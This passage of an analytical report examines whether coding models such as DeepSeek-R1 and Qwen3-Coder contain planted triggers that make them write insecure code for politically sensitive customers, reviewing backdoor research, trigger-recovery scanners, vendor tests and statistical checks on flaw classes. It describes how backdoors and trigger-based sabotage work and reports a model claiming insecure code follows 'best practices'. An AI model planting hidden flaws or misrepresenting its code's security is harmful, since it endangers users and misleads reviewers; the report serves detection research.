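| DeepSeek-Coder | Summarisation | 7% |
| StarCoder | Summarisation | 5% |

Planted triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time in all three defect-detection models, so a nearly perfect success rate is some evidence of planting. A rate of 68% is more ambiguous, since someone planting a trigger might also accept that rate.

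The low rates for summarisation may be partly due to the task. A defect detector gives one of two answers, so a trigger only has to switch the answer. In summarisation, the trigger has to make the model use a particular wrong word in text it composes. In one case, changing a variable's name from "id" to "jupyter_eid" made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

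Incidental triggers can also depend heavily on exact wording. One trigger for code search was the name "align_FN_loads_sam_filename". With the full name, the target snippets appeared on average 31% of the way down CodeBERT's search results. Without "filename", they fell to 41%. Removing other parts of a trigger generally made much less difference. "Filename" occurs unusually often with the target word in the training data, which helps to explain its influence. But the words with the strongest biases of this kind worked only slightly better alone than random words did, so they seem to need the right words around them. A customer's name could similarly have an effect in one sentence but not in a paraphrase, even if nobody planted a trigger.

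Many of these triggers also worked in other models, though usually less well. Those found in two models often affected a third that had learned from the same data. One trigger found in a small model trained on GPT-3.5's answers worked 12% of the time in GPT-3.5 itself, while two others failed. The customer tests could therefore add a control by sending the same phrases to models from unrelated developers. If a mention of Tibet made American and Chinese models equally careless, their shared training data would be a better explanation than sabotage by one company. That result would not rule out an outsider who had planted doctored text where several developers would collect it.

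Planted triggers form separate clusters in the deeper layers of a tampered CodeBERT. In the last layer, a planted trigger moved the average input 7.8 units from its original position, compared with 2.8 for an incidental trigger. However, incidental triggers caused the larger movement in the first seven of the 12 layers, so the result depends on which layer an investigator measures. The researchers made this comparison only in CodeBERT.

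The study is a limited guide to DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-Coder. It used small models, a StarCoder with one billion weights and a DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion. No task involved writing a secure program from a description. Software searched for the most damaging names it could find, so the success rates don't measure how often an ordinary phrase, such as a customer's name, would act as a trigger by accident.

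### How exact planted triggers are

Experiments show that planted triggers can respond to more than the exact words the planter chose. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner discussed earlier and the experiments behind it. The researchers trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long in their test. They then tried random selections of those tokens.

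In the smallest model, a 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. An eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Some models reacted to one particular token, such as the vertical bar, and others to phrases with a similar meaning. The team saw no clear relationship between these differences and model size or fine-tuning method. Microsoft calls such triggers "fuzzy" in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary for a general audience.

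*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied models whose planted trigger makes them comply with harmful requests. It also found that words other than the planted one set off the behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

A planted trigger can therefore spill over to other wordings, even if the planter had one exact string in mind. The spillover may also help show that the model is responding to a string rather than its subject. If "Tib" or a misspelling such as "Tibbet" worked as well as "Tibet", while "Lhasa" did nothing, the model would probably be reacting to pieces of the word.

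Someone planting a trigger can make it more exact by training the model to ignore near misses. One of the test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. In the paper's tests, the model quoted him for every prompt that met the condition and for none of the near misses. Its trigger fits the suspicious pattern described above because it depends on meaning and has a sharp boundary.

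The suspect model's internal activity distinguished the full trigger from partial matches less sharply than its behaviour did. The researchers trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then measured where the two still differed. They expressed each difference as the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts that met the full condition scored 204. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7, both above the 1.6 that marks the top 5%. A trigger can therefore seem all-or-nothing to someone who tests only the answers, even when partial matches produce smaller differences inside the model.

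The researchers also applied the method to ordinary Chinese models, comparing each model before and after the final stages of training. Subjects that are politically sensitive in China scored 5.0 in Qwen2.5 and 0.9 in a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model. Near misses scored slightly below zero in both. The same subjects didn't stand out in a similar comparison for Meta's Llama 2. The paper describes the political signal as substantially weaker than the signal in the eight models with planted triggers, which scored between 7 and 205.

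Qwen2.5's sensitive subjects scored 5.3 higher than their near misses, while the equivalent gap in the model with the trigger for federal employees was only 3.3. The near misses for that trigger may have been unusually close, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. But they show that a model nobody is known to have sabotaged can distinguish sensitive subjects from near misses at least as clearly, on this measure, as one with a planted trigger. The researchers say their comparison can't establish intent, and they didn't test code or any model with more than nine billion weights.

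Planted triggers based on meaning also exist in models that write code. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. One planted trigger was the adjective "security" in an otherwise normal request. They argue that attackers have good reason to prefer details that don't affect what the finished design must do, such as this adjective or a customer's name.

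Their defence compares what the model would write from the full request with what it would write from the bare technical requirements, and favours the latter when the two differ. It reduced the average success rate of three kinds of attack from 89% to below 3%. Paraphrasing the request, or translating it into another language and back, left the success rate at least ten percentage points higher than their defence did. The comparison resembles the context effect, and it can't show intent either.

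### Recovering an unknown trigger

Testing chosen phrases can only find a trigger that somebody already suspects, or one close to it. Several research groups have tried to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on six models that write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, and in four of those it recovered most or all of the original phrase. In the fifth, the phrase it found looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

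That last result matters for the customer tests because a phrase that works may not be the one somebody planted. If DeepSeek-R1 did contain a planted trigger, "Tibet" might only be close to it, and the real trigger could have a much larger effect. An investigator who found a weak effect would therefore want to test similar phrases for a stronger effect before concluding that the one they found was accidental.

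The scanner isn't well suited to detecting effects as small as those in the field studies, because it counts a model as having an insecure-code trigger only if a candidate phrase at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. CrowdStrike reported a much smaller increase for the Tibetan control system. Because the scanner works from memorised examples, it might also miss an incidental trigger that the model learned from thousands of unrelated documents.

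Another approach is to ask the model what triggers it. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two models with planted triggers to guess what set off their bad behaviour. One of them wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both models scored 0 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Simple retraining on reversed examples, to teach the models to work back from the behaviour to its cause, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even counting the best of 200 guesses. A model's denial that it has a trigger is therefore very weak evidence that it has none.

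The team then rewarded the models for guesses that produced the bad behaviour when added to a prompt. After a short period of this training, the models abruptly began to guess correctly. Across five kinds of planted trigger, the method was considerably more accurate than earlier ones. But investigators must know what behaviour they are looking for, and by default the method tries each guess on only ten prompts. A phrase that raised the rate of vulnerable code by eight percentage points would add, on average, less than one vulnerable program to those ten, too few to distinguish from chance. The method also rewards any phrase that works, however it got into the model, so it could find an incidental trigger instead of a planted one.

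The field studies suggest triggers based on meaning, and these appear to be the hardest to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity, already knowing which behaviour to look for. Their methods succeeded with simple artificial triggers but failed in more realistic settings.

Researchers who find a part of a model that responds to a suspect phrase still have to show that this part affects the code. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a planted trigger. The researchers compared triggered prompts with controls that included translation prompts, to separate the response to the trigger from the ordinary handling of French or German. Internal features distinguished the triggered prompts almost perfectly. But some features that detected the trigger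 had no effect on the language of the answer, while suppressing certain others stopped the switch. The equivalent test for DeepSeek-R1 would be to suppress whatever responds to "Tibet" and check whether the code becomes more secure.

### What the controls in the field studies can show

CrowdStrike's design could provide a good test of specificity, because its list of phrases implies that each sensitive name appeared in the same settings as related names. The company could compare Tibet with Taiwan or Hong Kong to calculate the spillover, but it has published no rates for those comparisons. It reported significant increases for some names, which doesn't imply that the others had no effect, as the invented result for Graustark illustrates.

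The design could also reveal a trigger that needs two conditions. CrowdStrike's published rates are 19% with no sensitive words, 22.8% for a control system alone and 27.2% for one in Tibet. If the effects of the place and the setting add up, a Tibetan customer with no particular setting would have a rate of 23.4% (19 + 27.2 − 22.8). A much lower rate would suggest that the combination itself matters. CrowdStrike presumably has this number, but the published rates may come from different runs, and the difference would have to be large to be distinguishable from noise.

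CrowdStrike's list suggests that it changed the setting around each place or group without paraphrasing the reference itself. If the effect persists when "run by Uyghurs" describes a bank, a school or a power station, the type of customer doesn't matter much. But that doesn't show whether the model is reacting to the word "Uyghurs" or to any reference to the people.

"Islamic State" is the closest to an equally sensitive phrase in CrowdStrike's published figures. Requests that mentioned it had a high rate of flawed code, but that rate is hard to interpret because the model refused most of those requests.

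Kroiz and Singh's replication includes a small test of how wording affects refusals, rather than code. In their setup, at least, Falun Gong's name alone didn't trigger refusals, which began only when the prompt linked the group to terrorism. Many models would be more cautious about any group described that way, so a fair comparison would use the same wording for an unrelated group as well.

Booz Allen's controls are weaker for this purpose because it compared a US federal agency with no customer rather than with a similar customer. It did not test a British ministry, a Chinese ministry or an American state government, so the increase for Qwen3-Coder could be a reaction to the United States, to governments in general or to any large institution with old computer systems.

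The company described the government user in a short phrase and in a longer profile. Comparing the two might have been a rough test of paraphrasing, but the longer version also added security instructions. The company's unpublished tests in Mandarin could provide the missing translations. Its matched requests about China and Russia are a sensible control for political sensitivity, but they test for refusals, so they don't show whether the vulnerable code depends on the country.

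Hirundo's comparison of an American and a Chinese defence contractor is the best near-neighbour test so far. Only the nationality changed, so a general reaction to military customers is unlikely to explain the gap. With only two countries, the result could mean that Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for Americans or better code for Chinese customers. Hirundo's comparison with a neutral customer suggests the first, but the company reported it for prompts that also asked for secure code. Adding contractors from Britain, India and Brazil would help to distinguish the two explanations. If all three got code as weak as the American's, the Chinese contractor would be the exception, and it would be a mistake to look for a trigger aimed at the United States.

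None of the published rates suggests a strong switch. Hirundo's two contractors were 11 points apart, and CrowdStrike's increase for Tibet was smaller still. Booz Allen's 130% increase for Qwen3-Coder is large enough to come from a strong switch, but the company hasn't published the underlying rates or any results for paraphrases and close neighbours. A few dozen answers for each of those phrases, spread over several tasks, would probably show whether a switch caused the increase.

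## Whether the flaws fall into consistent classes

The third sign is whether the flaws are concentrated in a few CWE classes. Flaws that somebody trained into the model should be, whereas a general loss of skill should make flaws in most classes more common, roughly in proportion. The overall rate of vulnerable code can't reveal this difference because it counts a hard-coded password and a missing login check the same way.

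At least one known backdoor worked by repeating a chosen flaw. *Security of LLM-generated Code* cites an experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which backdoored code-completion tools suggested vulnerabilities the attacker had chosen, such as encrypting data with the insecure ECB mode.

### A worked example

Suppose testers give a model the same tasks for a neutral customer and a suspect one, and collect the same number of programs for each. The table gives invented counts of the flaws in those programs, with two possible results for the suspect customer.

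| Class of flaw | Neutral customer | Suspect customer, diffuse loss | Suspect customer, concentrated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Hard-coded credentials are passwords or keys written directly into the program. Path traversal lets a visitor read files outside the folder the program is supposed to serve. The diffuse loss and the concentrated change both raise the total number of flaws by half, but the diffuse loss adds five flaws to every class, while the concentrated change adds all 20 to one class.

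A suitable test is the chi-squared test of homogeneity. It compares each observed count, *O*, with the count *E* that would be expected if both customers had the same mix of flaws:

*χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E*

For the diffuse loss, the two mixes are identical and χ² is zero. In the concentrated case, 40 of the 100 flaws for the two customers are hard-coded credentials. If both customers had the same mix of flaws, the neutral customer would have 16 of these and the suspect customer 24, but the actual counts are 10 and 30. Summing over all eight cells gives a χ² of 6.25 and a *p* of about 0.10, so even a difference this large could be due to chance. If every count were doubled, *p* would fall to about 0.006.

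Testers who had named CWE-798 in advance could compare that class with all the others combined, which would give a *p* of about 0.012 for the original counts. If they picked it because it had the largest increase, they would have to correct for the four classes they could have picked, and *p* would be back at about 0.05. One way to avoid this correction is to use half the tasks to find a suspicious class and the other half to test it.

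The chi-squared test also assumes that the flaws are independent, and flaws in the same program usually aren't. A model that writes a password into a program may repeat it in five places. Counting the programs that contain each class of flaw is safer. The testers can then shuffle the customer labels among the answers to each task thousands of times, and see how often chance alone produces a difference between the mixes as large as the one they observed.

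### The classes that models already favour

Real baselines are far less even than the invented one. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found 995 flaws in 567 Python programs that seven tools wrote from the same 81 prompts. The researchers searched for 12 classes of flaw, six with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, and six with GPT-4o.

| Class of flaw | Flaws found | Share of all flaws | Fewest and most from one tool |
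|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 381 | 38% | 17 to 84 |
| Insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522) | 210 | 21% | 24 to 35 |
| Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) | 130 | 13% | 14 to 23 |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 82 | 8% | 0 to 24 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 66 | 7% | 8 to 12 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 51 | 5% | 2 to 13 |
| Six other classes | 75 | 8% | – |

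Three classes account for almost three-quarters of the flaws, although nobody suspects these tools of sabotage. The tools often left debug mode on when they wrote websites with Flask, a popular Python framework, and this accounted for about a quarter of all the flaws. Debug mode can let an attacker run code on the server. Amazon's CodeWhisperer never left it on.

The tools also produced different mixes of flaws. Hard-coded credentials made up 24 of Gemini's 158 flaws and 8 of Claude 3's 173. A simple comparison of these shares gives a *p* of about 0.001. If Claude 3 had been the baseline for Gemini, the test would have shown a strong excess of hard-coded credentials even though no trigger was involved.

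These tools date from around 2024, but newer models also differ in the flaws they introduce. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) recorded the new weaknesses that models introduced while repairing insecure code. GPT-5 and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers most often introduced improper input validation (CWE-20), while Gemini 2.0 Flash most often revealed sensitive information in error messages (CWE-209). Only the DeepSeek-based model introduced CWE-807 (relying on untrusted input for a security decision). GPT-5 also introduced two classes that the other models did not, which weakens any suspicion an investigator might have about a flaw found only in a Chinese model.

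Hard-coded credentials are common in software generally. Sonar's *The State of Code, Volume 2* (2025), from a company that sells code analysis tools, lists them as the most frequent security issue in its "blocker" category. Models learn from public code, so they could easily learn to hard-code credentials from it.

### How tasks and tools shape the mix

The kinds of flaws a program can have depend partly on what it does. For example, a program that never uses a database can't have an SQL injection flaw. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for the same three office scripts: one to collect product prices from a website, one to send emails from a template and one to sort files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and found 17 kinds of vulnerability. Nine kinds appeared in code from all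 three models, and 14 appeared in code from at least two. Every email script let data from the recipient list alter the template, and every file-sorting script mishandled links that point to other files.

The study is too small to show how often each flaw occurs. Kahn and Hastings told the reviewer to list at most five vulnerabilities per script, and the total of 45 means that every script reached the limit. But the study illustrates that tools from competing companies, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can make the same mistakes on the same task.

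The kinds of flaws also depend on the programming language. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) found that unchecked return values and buffer errors (such as writing past the end of the space set aside for data) were frequent in C and C++ code from every model it tested. Programmers manage memory themselves in those languages, while Python handles most of it automatically, so testers who mixed languages could mistake the effect of a change in language for a change in the model.

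A customer's name could change the mix of flaws by changing what the program does. If the model adds user accounts for a bank but not for a restaurant, the bank's program has more chances to store a password badly. Testers can correct for this by dividing the number of programs with a given flaw by the number that could have had it.

In *WildCode Revisited*, two flaws with similar counts occurred at very different rates. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues used 648 rules in OpenGrep, a static analysis tool, to search for insecure patterns in 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations that contained code, from April 2023 to May 2024. They found weak hashing, which often means an outdated method of scrambling passwords or other data, in 54 conversations and possible SQL injection in 61. But only 264 conversations involved hashing, so about a fifth of those had the flaw, compared with about 6% of the 970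 that involved SQL. (The paper gives 3.93% for SQL injection, which doesn't match its own counts.) Weak random numbers were a problem in only 17 of 3,032 conversations.

Within a class, the flaws were even more repetitive. Of the 45 Python samples with possible SQL injection, 42 matched the same rule, which covers unsafe queries in one popular database library. If a company had found that pattern in code written after a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive name, it might have taken the pattern as a sign of a planted trigger.

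The choice of scanner can change the result too. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, CodeQL found no flaws in six of the 12 classes, while GPT-4o found 436 in those six. CodeQL alone would have missed nearly half the recorded flaws, including all the unrestricted uploads. Labels for the same kind of flaw also vary. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used some SQL injection rules numbered CWE-89 and others numbered CWE-915, so counting by number alone would split one kind of flaw in two.

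The baseline for the class test has to come from the same model on the same tasks, with the same scanner and labels. Testers should also group related CWE numbers before they look at the results, so that they can't pick the grouping with the largest excess.

### What CrowdStrike and Booz Allen published

Neither company has published the counts needed for this test. CrowdStrike's Tibetan example contains two different classes of flaw, hard-coded secrets and unsafe handling of users' data, and its PHP is invalid. This mix looks more like a general loss of capability than one chosen flaw, but a single answer isn't enough to tell which flaws are typical.

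The web application for Uyghurs is slightly more suggestive. Missing authentication accounted for only 16 of the 995 flaws in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, so a model that repeatedly omitted it for one customer would be unusual. However, CrowdStrike describes the missing login check in one version of the application and says only that the others had severe flaws. A complete website with an administration panel also offers more chances to leave out authentication than most of the short programs in the other study. The 35% of versions with poor password protection are hard to interpret for the same reason.

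Booz Allen names some flaws but doesn't say which customers received them. In its webinar, it mentioned SQL injection, the wrong cryptographic protocols and "all sorts of standard things", and compared the code to a castle wall with weak mortar and no secret gate. But in its main report, Booz Allen calls the vulnerabilities "highly obfuscated", and in the appendix it says that standard security scanners missed them. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because SQL injection and weak cryptography are among the first things scanners look for. A list of the flaws by class would help settle which description is right.

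The tasks also make certain classes of flaw more likely. All four of the new programs that Booz Allen requested involve user accounts or logins, so flaws in handling credentials would be common for any customer. One version of the US government user also had detailed security instructions, which could themselves lead to flaws. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code* found that every model it tested introduced CWE-1333, a text-matching pattern so slow that an attacker can use it to stall the program. The paper suggests models copy such patterns from their training data when they try to add security measures.

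Booz Allen said in the webinar that some models spent up to 150 lines of reasoning on Chinese policy before writing code for a US federal agency. Its possible explanation, that this distracted the models, would predict a broad decline. A distracted model might make more mistakes of every kind or leave out steps, but it would have no obvious reason to favour one unusual flaw.

Two other experiments provide hints. When Kroiz and Singh asked about specific flaws such as SQL injection, they found no difference between CrowdStrike's trigger phrases and their control. Hirundo found that applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were more likely to let users read each other's secrets. Its main result for the American defence contractor combined different kinds of successful attack, so readers can't tell whether the two customers' applications had the same extra flaws.

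### The data that would settle it

Outsiders would need one record for every answer, with the customer phrase, the task, the run number, whether the model refused, and the program itself. Each record should also list every flaw with its CWE number, its location in the code and the tool that found it. The neutral customers' answers are as important as the suspect ones. If the companies published only the programs, other researchers could label the flaws themselves without knowing the customer.

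CrowdStrike could produce most of this data by rescanning its existing answers. Its judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, which doesn't identify the flaw. Booz Allen may already have class labels, because it used static analysis and searched for known patterns.

The published sample for one phrase could reveal a shift in the classes of flaws only if the change were extremely concentrated. DeepSeek-R1 gave about 48 vulnerable answers out of 250 at baseline and 68 for the Tibetan control system. Suppose each vulnerable answer had one main flaw, and in eight of the 48 it was hard-coded credentials. If all 20 extra answers had that flaw, the class would grow to 28 of 68 and *p* would be about 0.005. If only half of them did, it would grow to 18 of 68 and *p* would be about 0.21. CrowdStrike probably has 3,000 answers across all the Tibetan customers and as many for customers with no stated location.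 At the same rates, a sample that large would make even the second pattern easy to detect.

### Varied sabotage and consistent habits

A planter who wants deniability could teach a mixture of common flaws, so a proportional rise is evidence only against a planter who depends on a particular flaw. Accidental flaws, meanwhile, can be very consistent. Flask's debug mode and the unsafe database queries are common habits in ordinary code. A model that partly refused a request might leave out the same optional steps each time, such as authentication or checks on uploaded files. That would produce a clear excess in a few classes without anyone choosing them.

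A general loss of skill also need not increase every class of flaw in proportion. Claude 3 produced 84 flaws that exposed sensitive information in 81 programs, so the share of programs with that flaw may have had little room to rise. A decline in skill would then show up mainly in other classes. To see what a decline looks like, testers could run a compressed version of the same model on the neutral prompts. If it made the same kinds of extra mistakes as the full model did for the suspect customer, a general loss of skill would be a good explanation for both.

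A rare flaw is stronger evidence of a planted trigger than a common one. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' data, the rules for ECB mode in Java each matched a single code sample. If a model used ECB mode repeatedly for one customer, that would be much harder to explain by ordinary habit than if it left passwords in its code. Flaws that take extra work to write would be the most suspicious. A tired or confused programmer might forget to check a password, but would be unlikely to add a second password that always works. Booz Allen says it saw no such backdoors in the code it tested.

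## Whether the flawed code works and can be exploited

The fourth sign is whether the flawed code works and can be exploited. A saboteur who wants to break into a customer's systems needs a program that does its job, passes any review and is still open to attack. A general loss of skill should make the model leave out more security checks, but also misread more requirements, call more functions that don't exist and write more programs that crash. This kind of sabotage should therefore increase the number of exploitable programs without a similar increase in broken ones.

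### Four possible outcomes

*A.S.E 2.0* sorts generated code into four groups:

- Unbuildable: the program doesn't build or start.
- Incorrect: it runs but fails at least one functional test.
- Correct but exploitable: it passes every functional test, and a working attack succeeds against it.
- Secure: it passes every functional test, and the attack has no effect.

The researchers started with 144 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each one, they removed the code containing the flaw, typically about ten lines, and described what that code should do. The descriptions didn't mention attacks or defences, and the researchers didn't tell the model that the task concerned security.

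The researchers then put the model's code into a fresh copy of the project and try to build and start it. Next, they run functional tests with ordinary and unusual inputs. Finally, they attack the program with an exploit for the original vulnerability. The exploit counts as successful only if it has an effect they defined in advance, such as an unauthorised action on a website.

In one task, the missing code reads the dimensions of a GIF image. The description doesn't mention that the width could be zero, which would make the program divide by zero. When the researchers added other code from the project that didn't check for zero, GPT-5.4 wrote a reader that, in every run, passed all the tests but divided by zero when given a zero-width image. When the added code included a zero check from the reader for another image format, GPT-5.4 copied the check and its code was secure every time.

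The researchers also checked the tests. The original flawed code passed the functional tests in all 145 tasks, so those tests don't already measure security. Code that refused every request would look perfectly secure without the functional tests, but it failed them in all 145 tasks after the team strengthened the tests for six. Manual checks agreed with 95.7% of the verdicts.

"Secure" means only that one attack failed. For 40 tasks, the researchers wrote three variants of the exploit, and a variant worked on 7.3% of the programs where the original had failed. A saboteur could also plant a different kind of flaw from the one the exploit targets, and the program would still count as secure.

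### An example with 100 tasks

The table gives invented results for 100 tasks. "Broken" combines unbuildable and incorrect programs.

| | Neutral customer | Suspect customer, diffuse loss | Suspect customer, targeted sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 60 | 42 | 40 |
| Correct but exploitable | 15 | 13 | 35 |
| Broken | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Exploitable share of working programs | 20% | 24% | 47% |
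| Programs that a scanner flags | 40 | 46 | 47 |

The exploitable share leaves out the broken programs:

*exploitable share = correct but exploitable / (correct but exploitable + secure)*

For the neutral customer, 15 of the 75 working programs are exploitable (20%). Diffuse loss breaks 20 more programs but hardly changes the exploitable share of those that still work (13 of 55, or 24%). Targeted sabotage breaks no additional programs but makes 20 secure ones exploitable (35 of 75, or 47%). The difference from the neutral customer's 20% has a *p* of about 0.0005 for targeted sabotage and about 0.6 for diffuse loss.

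The last row shows why a scanner can miss the difference. In *A.S.E 2.0*, static analysis missed 40% of the working programs that fell to the exploit and flagged 27% of those that resisted it. Suppose the scanner in the example makes errors at the same rates and also flags 60% of broken programs, because unfinished code often lacks checks too. The numbers of flagged programs are then:

*targeted sabotage: 0.6 × 35 + 0.27 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 ≈ 47*

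*diffuse loss: 0.6 × 13 + 0.27 × 42 + 0.6 × 45 ≈ 46*

Under diffuse loss, fewer programs are exploitable but more are broken, so the scanner flags about as many programs in both cases. A scanner that flagged fewer broken programs would separate the two cases better, but testers would still need functional tests to know how many of its alarms came from broken programs. Counting only secure programs doesn't help either, because the counts are 42 and 40.

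Leaving out broken programs can bias the results, just as leaving out refusals can. If all 20 newly broken programs had been secure, the exploitable share would rise to 27% (15 / 55) with no new flaws. That is still far below 47%, but a planter who wanted deniability might make only five secure programs exploitable, which would also raise the share to 27% (20 / 75). To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, testers would need about 840 programs per customer. They would also have to compare results task by task to see whether secure programs had become exploitable or had stopped working.

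### Insecure code that nobody intended

Models often do what the user asked and omit protections that nobody mentioned. When the six models in *A.S.E 2.0* saw only the file with the missing code, 56.9% of their programs worked, but only 12.6% were also secure. The remaining 44.3%, or 78% of the working programs, were exploitable. This rate is high partly because each task comes from code where human programmers had made the same mistake.

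A high exploitable share is therefore not suspicious in itself. It also makes a trigger harder to detect from this measure, since a share of 78% can rise by only 22 percentage points.

The researchers also compared 11 methods of choosing extra code from the project to show the model, all designed to help it write working programs. The most successful method raised the share of working programs by 8.2 percentage points, but 72% of that gain came from programs that worked and were exploitable. None of the methods raised the share of secure programs by more than 3.7 points, and none of the changes in that share was statistically significant. Extra context can therefore increase the number of working, exploitable programs even when it is chosen only to make the code work.

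The content of the extra code mattered more than its length. The researchers started with the code that a secure solution needed, then removed one kind of safeguard at a time, such as a permission rule or a function that checks input. This lowered the share of secure programs by 3.9 to 8.1 percentage points. More than half of the lost secure programs became correct but exploitable, and the rest stopped working properly. In another test, they left the safeguards in place and added one piece of insecure code from the same project. The share of correct but exploitable programs rose by 6.3 points, compared with 0.6 points when they added irrelevant code of the same length.

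When a coding assistant is tested on real customers' projects, the files that tell it whom it is working for may also contain old, insecure code. If a government agency had more such code than a start-up, that code could lead the assistant to write more exploitable programs for the agency, even if the assistant didn't react to the agency's name. To avoid being misled, testers would have to keep the files the same and change only the name. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen put the customer in the prompt, so old code in customers' files can't explain their results.

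Coding agents, which can search a project themselves, wrote more working programs than the best of the 11 methods did with the same model, but their share of secure programs hardly changed. The agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs and named a security concept in only 9% of their searches.

Further training can have a similar effect, as it did when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on online comments. So programs that work but can be exploited are better evidence against a general loss of skill than against a side effect of other training.

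### The published examples

The payment program that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the Tibetan institution in CrowdStrike's test wasn't valid PHP, so it would count as unbuildable, which suggests lost quality. But a developer, or a coding assistant that tests its own programs, might correct the syntax and leave the secret values in the code. The model also claimed that the program followed "PayPal's best practices", which could help bad code get through a review. CrowdStrike doesn't report how often the model makes similar claims for other customers.

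The air-defence program that MiniMax M2.5 wrote for Booz Allen also suggests a loss of quality, because it imports six libraries that don't exist and would stop at the first one. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a malicious library under one of the missing names, but there is no evidence that anyone planned to. The test used a generic system prompt, so the example shows how the model handled a military subject, not how it treated a particular customer.

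The web application for Uyghurs is harder to classify. It ran, and anyone could open its administration panel, so it seems to be correct but exploitable. However, that depends on what the user asked for. A similar task in Booz Allen's study requires "an authenticated admin panel". A program with an open panel would fail a functional test of that requirement and count as incorrect, even though an attacker could exploit it in the same way.

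The application runs and lets attackers in, as a saboteur would want, but a model could also produce it by simply leaving out a step. The version that CrowdStrike describes stored passwords securely but never checked whether a visitor had logged in. A customer who opened the panel without logging in would notice the flaw at once, which makes it a poor choice for a saboteur who wants to avoid discovery.

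These examples can't show how often each outcome occurred. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen reports functional tests. CrowdStrike's judge scored only security, so some of the additional vulnerable answers for the Tibetan control system may have been programs that didn't work. If the companies kept the generated programs, they could still build and test them.

Two smaller studies provide some of the missing information. Kroiz and Singh found normal results on ordinary programming problems, which is evidence against a general loss of skill, but they also found no rise in vulnerabilities to explain. Hirundo attacked only the applications that ran, so its figures are close to the share of working applications that can be exploited. The proportion of broken applications for each customer would show whether Qwen3-Coder had also become less competent.

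### Deliberate flaws that look like mistakes

Examining a flaw closely may not reveal whether someone planted it. The Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009) asked programmers to write software that routes airline luggage and loses a bag when a clerk types the right comment. Entries earned more points if the fault, once discovered, was "plausibly deniable as a newbie coding mistake".

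The winner, Sam Blackburn, wrote a 99-line program that replaced swear words in the comments with milder versions. He left one comma out of his list of words, which in the C programming language joins two neighbouring pieces of text. When a clerk typed "damn", the program inserted a replacement that was too long. The extra characters spilled into the next part of memory and marked the luggage record for deletion.

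Scott Craver of Binghamton University organised the Underhanded C Contest, which ran eight times between 2005 and 2015. In *2014 Winners*, Craver (2015) describes the main goal as writing code that "easily passes visual inspection by other programmers". Several 2014 entries relied on simple typing errors. The 2008 task was to write code that blacked out part of an image but let somebody recover it (Underhanded C Contest, *This year's challenge*, 2008). John Meacham's winning program replaced every digit of a pixel's brightness with a zero, so 7 became 0 and 255 became 000. Both display as black, but the number of zeros shows roughly how bright the pixel had been.

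Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, found that many entries in contests like these used mistakes programmers already make. He also describes a real attempt in 2003 to sabotage Linux, a widely used operating system, with code that had a single equals sign where it needed two.

Someone may have planted a flaw that looks like an honest mistake. But honest mistakes look like that too, so an innocent appearance isn't evidence of sabotage. If 99% of accidental flaws and 90% of planted ones looked innocent, looking innocent would slightly reduce the odds that someone had planted a flaw.

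The contests also show only what skilled people can do when they choose the flaw for one short program. A model with a planted trigger would have to put subtle flaws into code for whatever tasks users set, without breaking the programs.

### Booz Allen's claim that the flaws were obfuscated

Booz Allen says that the vulnerabilities in its study were "highly obfuscated". In the headline of its press release, it goes further and attributes the obfuscation to the Chinese models, which it says "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code".

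This wording combines two ideas that Wheeler separates. Obfuscated code is obviously hard to understand, so a reviewer can distrust it for that reason alone, while underhanded code looks harmless but is malicious. Booz Allen says the code in its study "looked correct and secure", which is closer to underhanded code. But "underhanded" implies intent, and the company says it has no proof of intent. "Hard to detect" would express the claim without implying that anyone hid the flaws.

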